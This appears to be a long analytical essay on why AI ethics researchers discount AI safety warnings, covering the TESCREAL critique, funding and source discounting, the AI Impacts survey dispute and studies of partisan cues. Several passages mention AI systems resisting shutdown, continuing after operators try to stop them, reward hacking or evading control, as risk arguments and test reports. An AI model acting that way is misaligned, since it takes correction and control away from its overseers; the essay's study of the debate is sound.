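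Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other six ideologies in the bundle are closely tied to it. Some people belong to several of the movements, and Gebru and Torres also find in them the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with IQ. The movements share a hope of utopia and a fear of apocalypse, and they expect AGI to bring one or the other. Billionaires who hold some of these views have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres conclude that the ideologies drive the race to AGI, though they accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold them.

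The rest of the paper is about the systems themselves. Engineers can test a product for safety when they know what it is for. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. Such systems also use a lot of energy and need datasets too large for their makers to document. The damage falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can also call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power.

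### What the premises support

These premises could support three conclusions: that the funders steer research, that their agenda does harm, and that their claims about risk are false.

The evidence about money mostly supports the claim about steering. Anthropic could not have grown as it did without large early investments, and young researchers are more likely to study a problem if someone will pay them to. Research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues on how donors built up the AI safety field also supports the claim. It is harder to tell how much the money changed researchers' beliefs, rather than helping people who already held those beliefs find jobs.

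The harms to workers, artists and the climate are real whatever the ideology of the people who cause them. Tracing that ideology back to eugenics adds little to the case that these harms exist, since a data centre uses the same amount of electricity whatever its owner believes. These ideologies are probably not necessary for the harm either. Meta, for example, trained large language models on vast amounts of other people's writing while its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the idea that AI threatened humanity.

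The premises give the least support to the conclusion that the risk claims are false. Ancestry, motive and money have no bearing on what an AI system can do. The engineering premise even supports the opposite conclusion, because if nobody can properly test a general-purpose system, people have less reason to be confident of controlling it. A race between companies makes this worse. Anyone who accepts Gebru and Torres's description of the industry therefore has more reason to fear loss of control, provided that the systems become capable enough. Gebru doubts that they will, and she advised Truthdig's audience not to believe the hype about superintelligence, but that is a separate judgement about the technology, which the funding does not establish.

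Gebru did object to one argument for taking the risk seriously. More than ten years earlier, somebody back from an effective altruism conference had told her that even a minuscule chance of extinction by AI outweighed everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Torres cites an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would then save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Gebru found this ridiculous, as many philosophers do. But the argument is about how much a tiny risk should matter, so someone can reject it and still think the risk is large.

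Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism. Reading scholars who were not white men made its vision of the future look impoverished. The philosophical arguments for it were weaker than Torres had hoped. And the history of utopian movements suggested that people who think they are building paradise may excuse violence. All three reasons concern values and their consequences rather than the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

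Gebru's memories are also some evidence that her dislike came before her disbelief. She recalls that when someone first described effective altruism to her, its abstract way of planning good deeds "rubbed me the wrong way". She later heard that Thiel had given the keynote at the conference, and she heard the argument about AI only after that. This is the reverse of the order Bristow and colleagues suggested, in which disagreement about out-of-control AI comes first and suspicion of the other camp follows. But she was speaking ten years later to a sympathetic audience, and her recollection cannot prove that her dislike caused her verdict. In the same account she also objects to tiny probabilities, an objection she could have made to anybody.

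### Replies to the TESCREAL label

One reply from the left is James Hughes and Eli Sennesh's essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University when the two discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). They argue that critics have combined several philosophies into one toxic bundle and blamed a Silicon Valley elite for promoting it, much as conspiracy theorists explain politics. They would prefer a left-wing futurism that corrects the flaws in these philosophies.

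The charge of conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres rely on grants, conferences and published statements rather than secret plots, and the overlaps between the movements are easy to find. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case when they object to bundling the movements together, because the same people can belong to several movements even if the ideas don't depend on one another.

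Brennan develops that objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with its own ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But people who share assumptions can hold different beliefs, and Brennan complains that Torres assumes anyone who accepts one of these ideas accepts them all, when effective altruists often worry about AI without being transhumanists.

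Torres has denied this in an FAQ about the term, which says that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not count as "TESCREALists". That exemption does not cover Brennan's example of someone who worries about advanced AI but rejects transhumanism.

Brennan also disputes that concern about AI rests on minuscule probabilities. People who worry about it generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and few, if any, have rearranged their lives over a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers call arguments from tiny chances of enormous stakes "Pascal's mugging", and people in the movement usually treat them as a paradox to solve. Brennan's argument is stronger here, at least against Gebru's anecdote, because rejecting one enthusiast's expected-value calculation does not answer someone who puts the chance at 10% within a few decades.

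Brennan says the underlying disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may drive humanity extinct within 30 years will put AI first, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change causes extinction. At those odds, a longtermist with no greater danger to fear would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. But later in the same essay Brennan contradicts this account by saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Agreement on the odds also wouldn't settle Gebru's complaint about workers, who deserve decent treatment whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

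Torres is also an awkward example of someone who rejects warnings about the future. Brennan reports that Torres, despite the quarrel with longtermists, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

### When a source's interests are evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is false. For example, a tobacco company's report of a fire at its factory may well be true. Source discounting means giving a claim less weight because of the speaker's interests, record or allegiance, and it is often sensible. Basic probability theory can distinguish the two.

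Suppose someone thinks a risk has a 5% chance of being real before hearing any warning. An independent expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.3 if it were not, since even careful people raise false alarms. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is real in 50, and the expert warns in 45 of those. The expert also warns in 285 of the 950 cases where the risk is not real. Of the 330 warnings, 45 are correct, so a warning raises the probability from 5% to about 13.6%.

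Now suppose that the speaker's salary depends on sounding the alarm, and that he warns with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real. Across 1,000 cases, 50 of them real, he issues 45 correct warnings and 855 false ones. The probability that the risk is real after he warns of it is 45 in 900, or 5%, the same as before. His financial interest makes his warning uninformative, but it doesn't make the risk any less likely.

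The same method works for less extreme cases. All the numbers are invented, and each row starts from 5%.

| Speaker | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.6% |
| Expert with some interest in alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.3% |
| Expert who warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0% |
| Expert who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

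A warning would lower the probability below 5% only if the speaker warned more often when the risk was not real than when it was. Few donors would want that, and a financial interest alone does not produce it. A critic who concludes that a warning is false because effective altruists paid for it is therefore claiming more than the funding supports.

Gebru discounts Musk's warnings fairly. She says he raises the alarm whenever he feels he cannot control a company that claims to be building AGI, and then starts his own. He did so around OpenAI's founding in 2015 and again in 2023, when he signed the pause letter in March and announced his company xAI in July, though Gebru remembers the letter and the announcement as a day apart. If ownership of the leading company predicts his warnings better than the state of the technology does, the warnings are weak evidence of danger.

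It is harder to discount everyone in the TESCREAL bundle in this way. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both belong to it, but Yudkowsky predicts extinction and Andreessen promises abundance. Membership cannot make people warn of danger regardless of the facts if many members do not warn at all. A critic would need to show that a particular donor rewards a particular message.

Funding also matters when people count warnings. Two independent experts of the kind in the first row would together raise the probability from 5% to about 32%. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability rises only to 13.6%. A donor can cause such repetition just by hiring people who already agree. Twenty institutes with one funder may therefore be much weaker evidence than twenty separate opinions, even if everyone in them is honest.

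This is why it matters that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried late in their careers. Torres recalls that longtermists struggled for years to get them interested, so neither owed his reputation to the movement. Gebru traces Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark, and connects Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She may be right about how they came across the idea, but people usually learn an argument from someone who believes it, so disqualifying converts for that reason would rule out most changes of mind.

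All of this concerns testimony, where the listener has to trust the speaker, rather than arguments the listener can check. Suppose a researcher paid by an effective altruist argues that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. None of the premises is about the donor, so a reader can judge the argument by looking for a flaw in the reasoning, or by building a system and seeing what it does.

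Most research combines claims that outsiders can check with claims they must take on trust. When an AI company reports that its model resisted shutdown in a test, outsiders can judge whether the test was a good one, but they have to trust that the company reported every run. They are right to discount what they must take on trust, and independent researchers can reduce how much that is by repeating the test.

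### How physicians judged drug-company trials

Medicine has better evidence than AI on how people use information about funding. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues wrote short summaries of clinical trials of three imaginary drugs and sent them to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom replied. The team randomly varied the rigour of the trial (high, medium or low) and the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or mentioned no funder.

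The physicians responded to both a trial's rigour and its funder. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after one of medium rigour. The odds were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (an odds ratio of 0.52), and this difference was similar at every level of rigour.

Some of this distrust is reasonable. Drug companies have buried unfavourable results before, and a physician reading a summary cannot check whether other trials went unpublished. But the physicians also rated the same methods as less rigorous when the summary named a company than when it named no funder, so knowing who paid seems to have changed how they saw the work itself.

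This makes it harder to sort critics of AI safety by the reasons they give. Someone may sincerely object to a study's method, yet have noticed the flaw, or thought it serious, because of who funded the study. The experiment does not measure how often this happens in AI, where the claims are vaguer and the critics often know the people they are criticising. It does show that funding can play a part even when the stated objection is to method.

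### The dispute over AI Impacts

In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey drew alarming headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to it, some about its funding and others about its method.

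The objection about money was that AI Impacts had received it from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers, whom the article does not name, suggested that the effective altruism movement might have influenced how the survey framed its questions about existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns, added that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming. She may have been right, but the movement's popularity has no bearing on whether the survey's questions were fair.

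The AI researchers named in the article talked mostly about method. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. The assumption matters because someone who sees a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall danger from it at 5%. Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analyzed the risk carefully before answering, and nobody asked them to justify their predictions.

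Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking the survey. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. He also called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from urgent present problems. The second complaint is about the survey's effect, and he could hold it even if every question had been clear.

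Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell of the 2023 debate), criticised the sample. AI Impacts had recruited from leading AI conferences but left out FAccT and another conference on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had, and that junior researchers and people keen to be heard would therefore be overrepresented. About 20,000 people were invited and roughly one in seven answered. Such a low response rate could have biased the results, but the rate alone doesn't show in which direction.

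One way to sort these objections is to ask whether each would hold if the US National Science Foundation had paid for the same survey. Dietterich's point about the assumption and Mitchell's about the missing conferences would be just as strong. The suspicion about framing would lose most of its force unless somebody could point to slanted questions. The questions would then be the evidence, and the funder would only help explain the slant.

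After criticism of the methods used in earlier editions, Katja Grace's team invited more people from more conferences. Grace, who led the survey, defended the choice of subject by saying that at least one survey ought to ask researchers about extinction. She had no similar way to answer the complaint about money. "I could probably denounce EA or something," she said, then pointed out that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. She added that beliefs at AI Impacts were more varied than people thought. The piece is relevant evidence, because a group that publishes the case against its supposed conclusion is less likely to be one that would warn of extinction whatever the evidence. These claims come from Grace herself, though anyone can read the piece.

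### The same test for other funders

If effective altruist money discredits warnings about extinction, then technology companies' money should discredit a good deal of AI ethics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of health research. Among computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies, as had more than half of those who had written about ethics. Companies have also employed ethicists directly, including Gebru at Google and Mitchell at Hugging Face.

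Few people would conclude that Google's funding made Gebru's findings about biased language models false. Google had reason to dislike the findings, which puts her in the last row of the table, among experts who lose by warning. Her departure makes the findings more credible and is also evidence that a funder can punish research it dislikes. Funding matters here because of the funder's particular interest, so a critic has to ask what each funder stands to gain from each message.

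It would be inconsistent to reject safety research because of its funders while accepting company-funded ethics research without scrutiny. Gebru has largely applied the same standard to her own side. She left corporate research and founded her institute to counter the influence of large technology companies, so nobody can fairly accuse her of noticing only the other camp's donors.

It is hard to tell what interests lie behind AI safety funding. Gebru argues that warnings of doom promote AI companies by making their products sound powerful, which is plausible if a company keeps selling. But some donors who fund AI safety also support groups that want governments to restrict or halt the most advanced AI, which would cost the companies money. An expert with incentives in both directions may lean either way, so a critic who wants to discount the expert's claim has to say which incentive is stronger.

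In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, an opponent with very different politics, made a similar argument. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that he wrote an essay for the American outlet The Free Press. He argued that effective altruism had caused an unfounded panic about AI and that its adherents were trying to take control of the technology away from ordinary Americans. As a warning, he cited Bankman-Fried, who promised to spend his fortune on protecting humanity from existential risk and was later convicted of stealing billions from his customers.

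Gebru had cited effective altruism and its disgraced donor, Bankman-Fried, to argue that companies should stop trying to build AGI, and Sankar cited them against people who want to slow AI down. The facts about Bankman-Fried are consistent with both conclusions, so they can't be used to choose between them. Anyone who finds the association damning in Gebru's article should find it equally damning in Sankar's, and would then have to discount Sankar too, because his company, Palantir, profits when governments buy AI without hesitation. Many of Palantir's critics fear the surveillance that its software makes possible, so people who agree about effective altruism may still disagree about which other AI risks are real.

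Sankar's essay opens with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic does not fit its argument well. Two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left Google DeepMind at around the same time with similar warnings. They may have been wrong, and Engels went on to a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where worrying about AI is not a disadvantage. But all three left salaried jobs at companies that make money by building AI, and Bankman-Fried's fraud does not explain why.

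## Group loyalty and the effect of a named source

An AI ethics researcher who thinks less of a warning after learning that an effective altruist wrote it might have a reason to distrust it, such as the interests of the writer's funder, or might be reacting only out of loyalty to their own group. Psychologists have studied this problem by showing people identical messages under different names, mostly in politics, where loyalties are strong and easy to identify.

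### How a label can change a judgement

The name on a message can be evidence of how reliable the message is, as a funder's name can. If people doubt a source only because of its record, their doubt should shrink when they can check the claim themselves, and they should doubt an ally with the same record just as much.

A name can also change what people take a message to mean. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes a 1948 study in which Solomon Asch told some students that their peers had a low opinion of "politicians". These students took the word to mean corrupt officials, while students who heard that their peers admired politicians thought of statesmen like Franklin D. Roosevelt. The phrase "loss of control" is just as open to interpretation. One reader may imagine a chatbot that becomes conscious and hates people, while another imagines software that continues a task after its operators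 try to stop it. Knowing who wrote a warning about loss of control could determine which of these a reader pictures.

Loyalty can also motivate people to reach a particular verdict. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for people's tendency to assess evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. In a post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology. He thinks a person's political outlook mostly indicates which people they have ties and share values with. Applied to AI, his theory implies that an ethics researcher has little to lose by being wrong about an AI takeover, since one person's opinion will hardly affect whether it happens. But the researcher could lose colleagues' respect by siding with effective altruists.

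### Party labels and welfare policy

Cohen tested how far a party label could change opinions of a welfare policy. He showed 48 liberal and 31 conservative students a made-up newspaper report each. In one version, the policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other, it paid $250 a month, offered partial insurance and stopped after 18 months. Hardly any real American programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. The report also said that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each party.

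The students rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Policy and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Once the students knew which party supported a policy, Cohen detected no tendency for liberals to prefer the generous one or conservatives the harsh one. The students had still noticed the content, because both groups thought better of a generous policy than a harsh one when Republicans supported it. Cohen suggests that people may trust a source more when it goes against its expected bias, much as they have reason to believe an expert who stands to lose by giving a warning.

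A second study, of 54 liberal students, included a version with no party label. The students preferred the generous policy (4.75) to the harsh one (3.31) when neither was labeled, but preferred a harsh Democratic policy (5.00) to a generous Republican one (3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did. In a third study, 31 conservatives compared both policies side by side, and labels reversed their preference too. They reported reading as carefully with the labels as without, and they remembered about as many details, so laziness does not seem to explain the result.

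Cohen's last study gives the best evidence of how the label worked. He showed 49 liberal students an article about a job-training programme and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. He then asked them to write an editorial, which they believed would inform policymakers. Of the students who saw no party label, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who thought Democrats opposed it wrote against it. The second group was also more likely to portray the programme as harsh, for example as a way of pushing people into menial work (54%, compared with 16% of the first group). As in Asch's study, the label seems to have changed people's idea of what they were judging.

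The students did not think this had happened to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence of party politicians at 3.43 on their own opinion, 5.24 on the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 on the average Republican. If AI researchers are similar, their explanations of why they reject a claim are weak evidence, and so are their explanations of why the other camp does. Häggström's psychological explanation for AI ethicists' views resembles the one that Cohen's students gave for their opponents' views. He could still be right, since the students' only mistake was to think that party labels influenced other people but not them.

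Cohen's samples were small, with about nine students for each figure in the table, and he chose students with strong views on politics and welfare. Because he always gave the positions of both parties, he could not tell whether students were following their own side or opposing the other. He also accepted that a policy's content would outweigh party loyalty if it were extreme enough. For example, liberals might well refuse to follow Democrats who wanted to abolish all welfare.

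### Opponents and experts

Research on peace negotiations distinguishes dislike of an opponent from loyalty to one's own side. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. The participants liked the plan less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

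Political camp mattered as well as nationality. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to an Israeli government that favoured compromise, Jewish hawks judged it relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side. So did Israeli Arabs, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks were reacting to a rival camp within their own nation. That is closer to the position of AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who often work in the same universities and companies.

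An earlier American survey by Lee Ross, one of Maoz's co-authors, and Constance Stillinger also included a neutral source. They asked people about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When people believed that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% for unnamed analysts and 44% for the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Most of the difference therefore came from distrust of Gorbachev rather than special trust in Reagan. If people react to AI risk claims in the same way, a critic could reject them out of dislike for effective altruism, without any loyalty to AI ethics. That would help explain why accelerationists and AI ethicists, who agree on little else, can both scorn the same warning.

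But distrusting an opponent's offer is often sensible. Gorbachev had an interest in a treaty that favoured the Soviet Union, and he knew things about Soviet forces that Americans did not. The same reasoning applies less well to the claim that AI systems could escape human control, because that is a factual claim rather than an offer, and it is either true or false for everyone.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, studied the reverse process, in which a claim affects people's opinion of its source. They showed about 1,500 American adults the credentials of fictional scientists with degrees and posts at leading universities. They varied whether each scientist described the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns as high or low, then asked participants whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

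In one study, when a scientist called climate change an established danger, people with individualistic values who favoured social hierarchy were over 70 percentage points less likely to accept him as an expert than people with egalitarian values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. If AI researchers behave this way, some critics may doubt Geoffrey Hinton's judgement because he warns of takeover, rather than reject his warning because they doubt his judgement. Asking people which experts they trust would then reveal little about why they reject the warning.

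### Loyalty or prior belief

These experiments show that labels and conclusions affect judgements, but they don't show that loyalty is the reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs. In one, researchers describe the same scientific method as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Random assignment shows that changing the conclusion or the source caused a difference in judgement. To attribute that difference to political motivation, researchers must also assume that the change affected nothing else that matters to people's reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails.

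How well a message fits what people already believe can affect how reliable they think its source is. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true. She knows that half of all laboratories are reliable and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. If 1,000 laboratories investigate claims like this one, 90 of the 500 reliable ones will report that the claim is true, 45 correctly and 45 by mistake. So will 250 of the 500 unreliable ones. A laboratory that supports the claim therefore has a 90 in 340 chance of being reliable, or about 26%, while one that rejects it has a 410 in 660 chance, or about 62%.

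The reader rated a laboratory lower because it disagreed with her, and she was right to do so given what she believed. Someone who started out 90% sure that the claim was true would rank the same laboratories in the opposite order. The two would look like rival partisans, though neither has any group loyalty. Part of the gap that Kahan and colleagues found could come from this kind of reasoning.

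Cohen's results are harder to explain by beliefs about welfare, because students with the same beliefs gave different answers depending on the party label. But the label also carries information. A liberal might reasonably assume that most House Democrats have read the bill and know of some benefit that the newspaper left out. Trusting them as advisers would produce much the same ratings as loyalty.

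Group loyalty may still play a part when people judge a paper by their prior beliefs, because it may have shaped those beliefs. An AI ethics researcher may judge a new paper on loss of control fairly, given what she already believes, but have formed those beliefs years earlier by trusting her friends. A 20-minute experiment cannot detect that earlier influence.

### Whether loyalty blocks arguments

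Even if loyalty lowers people's opinion of a claim, arguments for the claim may still persuade them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 48 persuasive messages on 24 political issues. They told some Americans that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position influenced people's opinions, but the messages persuaded them about as much whether or not they were told that he disagreed.

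In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand says that people treated the leader's view and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly independently reanalysed the results and found that they held up.

This finding limits what the association explanation can establish. A critic might rate a warning 4 out of 10 when it comes from a colleague and 2 when it comes from an effective altruist. If strong new evidence raised the ratings to 6 and 4, the critic would be unfair to the effective altruist but still open to persuasion. If the effective altruist's warning stayed at 2, loyalty would be keeping the critic from responding to the evidence. Tappin and colleagues' results resemble the first case, so a difference in ratings between sources isn't enough to show that critics of AI safety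 are beyond persuasion.

Evidence may change people's minds less in real disputes than in the experiment, where they learned what their leader thought but did not hear the arguments that friendly media would normally supply in his support. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify the belief that partisans are always biased reasoners. The qualification in its title applies to arguments between AI ethics and AI safety researchers on social media, which are hostile and sometimes end in personal confrontation.

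The amount of detail in a message also matters. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) ran experiments to find out why party labels have large effects in some cases and small ones in others. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on the label when they had clear information about the policy, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. This is compatible with Cohen's finding that knowledgeable students also followed their party, because knowing about welfare in general is different from having information about a particular bill.

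The result suggests that labels should matter most for short statements about AI. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a single sentence followed by a long list of signatories. It contained no argument, so readers could do little except decide whether they trusted the people on the list. Readers' judgment of a paper that explains how a system might evade control, and reports tests of each step, should depend less on its authors' reputation.

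### From voters to researchers

Most of these experiments concern politics, and researchers may respond differently from ordinary voters. Their training could help them judge a claim without relying on its source, but it could also strengthen the effect of group loyalty. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, as described in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, 2022), people who reason well are more divided along party lines, presumably because they are better at finding flaws in unwelcome evidence. This prediction is disputed. Studies of climate messages have mostly failed to support a related prediction, that telling the public about scientific consensus would only drive people further apart, though Kahan has criticised that work.

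Experts can respond to a label too, as the physicians did when they rated drug trials as less rigorous if a company had paid for them. A closer comparison is Jonathan Koehler's *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality* (1993), which surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. The scientists rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. Koehler thought much of the effect might be defensible as reasoning from prior belief.

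If AI researchers are like Koehler's scientists, loyalty and prior belief should most influence sweeping verdicts such as "science fiction" or "unsubstantiated", and least influence judgments about whether a particular test was sound. Their influence will also depend on how close a claim is to the researcher's own work. A sociologist who studies data labelling can assess a claim about labour conditions directly, but may have to rely on others about whether training could give a model hidden goals. A machine-learning engineer is in the opposite position. Each is nearer to a member of the public on the question outside their field, so the results from voters may apply to the same person on some AI risks and not on others.

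### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Experimenters could test this directly by asking published researchers from both camps to rate the same short claims about loss of control, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They would randomly attribute each claim to an AI ethics institute, to a safety institute with effective altruist funding, or to nobody. They would also vary the strength of the evidence and include both arguments that readers could check in full and claims they had to take on trust. Varying the author and the funder separately would show which affected the ratings.

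Participants would separately rate how probable the danger is, how much priority it deserves, whether the framing is sound and whether the topic is worth discussing. Several weeks earlier, in a separate survey, they would say how likely they think each danger is and how accurate they expect each institute to be. The experimenters could then compare people who start with similar beliefs and similar trust in the institutes, which would partly answer Tappin and colleagues' objection.

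The experiment would need far more people than Cohen's. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the label changes them by half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 16 × (1.5 ÷ 0.5)², or 144 people. With two camps and three labels, the experiment would need 864 researchers if each rated one claim. Asking each person to rate several claims under different labels would reduce the number.

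The table gives some possible results for AI ethics researchers who rate claims about loss of control.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Ratings rise with better evidence and stay the same under every label | The content explanation |
| Ratings fall under the effective altruist label, even for arguments that readers can check, and better evidence barely raises them | The association explanation, through loyalty |
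| Ratings fall under that label only when readers must take the institute's word | The association explanation, through reasoned source discounting |
| Ratings fall under that label but rise with better evidence under every label | Both explanations in part |
| Ratings stay low whatever the label and evidence | A firm prior belief, whose origin the experiment cannot trace |

The surveillance claims would help to interpret these results, because most AI ethics researchers already accept that danger. If they rated even a surveillance claim lower when it was attributed to effective altruists, they would probably be reacting to the group. If the label lowered their ratings only for claims about loss of control, they might simply distrust effective altruists on the subject that the movement pays people to warn about. Safety researchers should take the same test, since they may mark down their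 opponents just as much. They could, for example, rate the claim that high benchmark scores do not show reasoning, with some versions naming an ethics institute as the source.

False labels would be hard to maintain in a field where many people know one another's work. The experimenters could instead use accurate labels by choosing papers with authors from several institutes and more than one funder, then randomly selecting which institute or funder to mention.

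Removing the label might not hide the source, however, because a phrase like "existential risk" already suggests which camp a claim comes from. The experimenters could describe the same danger twice, once as "misaligned AI" and once as software that keeps running after its operators order it to stop. If ethics researchers accepted the second description but rejected the first on the same evidence, the wording alone might have led them to associate the claim with the other camp. The ethics researchers could fairly reply that the two descriptions mean different things, so researchers from both camps would first have to agree that they are equivalent.

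## Separate networks, venues and training

A researcher can reject a warning about AI, whoever wrote it, because nothing in her training makes it sound plausible. She learns from teachers and colleagues which problems are serious and what counts as evidence for them. If AI ethics and AI safety researchers learn these things from different people, each group may find the other's claims strange without disliking the people who make them.

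Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that scientists learn less from explicit rules than from worked examples, which teach them to recognise a good question and a good answer. A student of AI ethics might learn from the discovery that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers measured a product on sale and could say whom it failed. A student of AI safety might learn from cases of reward hacking, often in small artificial settings, which matter mainly for what they suggest about more capable systems. When the safety student offers a laboratory result as evidence for loss of control, the ethics student may ask whom it has hurt, because that is the standard her field taught her.

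Unfamiliarity and group loyalty lead to different predictions. If unfamiliarity is the cause, an ethics researcher should find the idea of losing control of AI just as odd when a friend explains it as when an effective altruist does. It should seem less odd once she has worked on the subject, even if she still thinks it unlikely. Unfamiliarity could have this effect, since Severin Field's survey of AI experts found that many did not know basic safety concepts.

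Differences in familiarity could also explain why critics accept the surveillance forecast. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Words for facial recognition, injustice and racial disparity appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost exclusively in the safety papers. An ethics researcher therefore reads about surveillance in her own field's papers, but has to go outside them to read about systems that escape control.

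Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the best-known critics, including Gebru and Torres, have known those arguments for years. It better explains the views of researchers who have never taken part in the dispute.

### How newcomers learn to worry about AI

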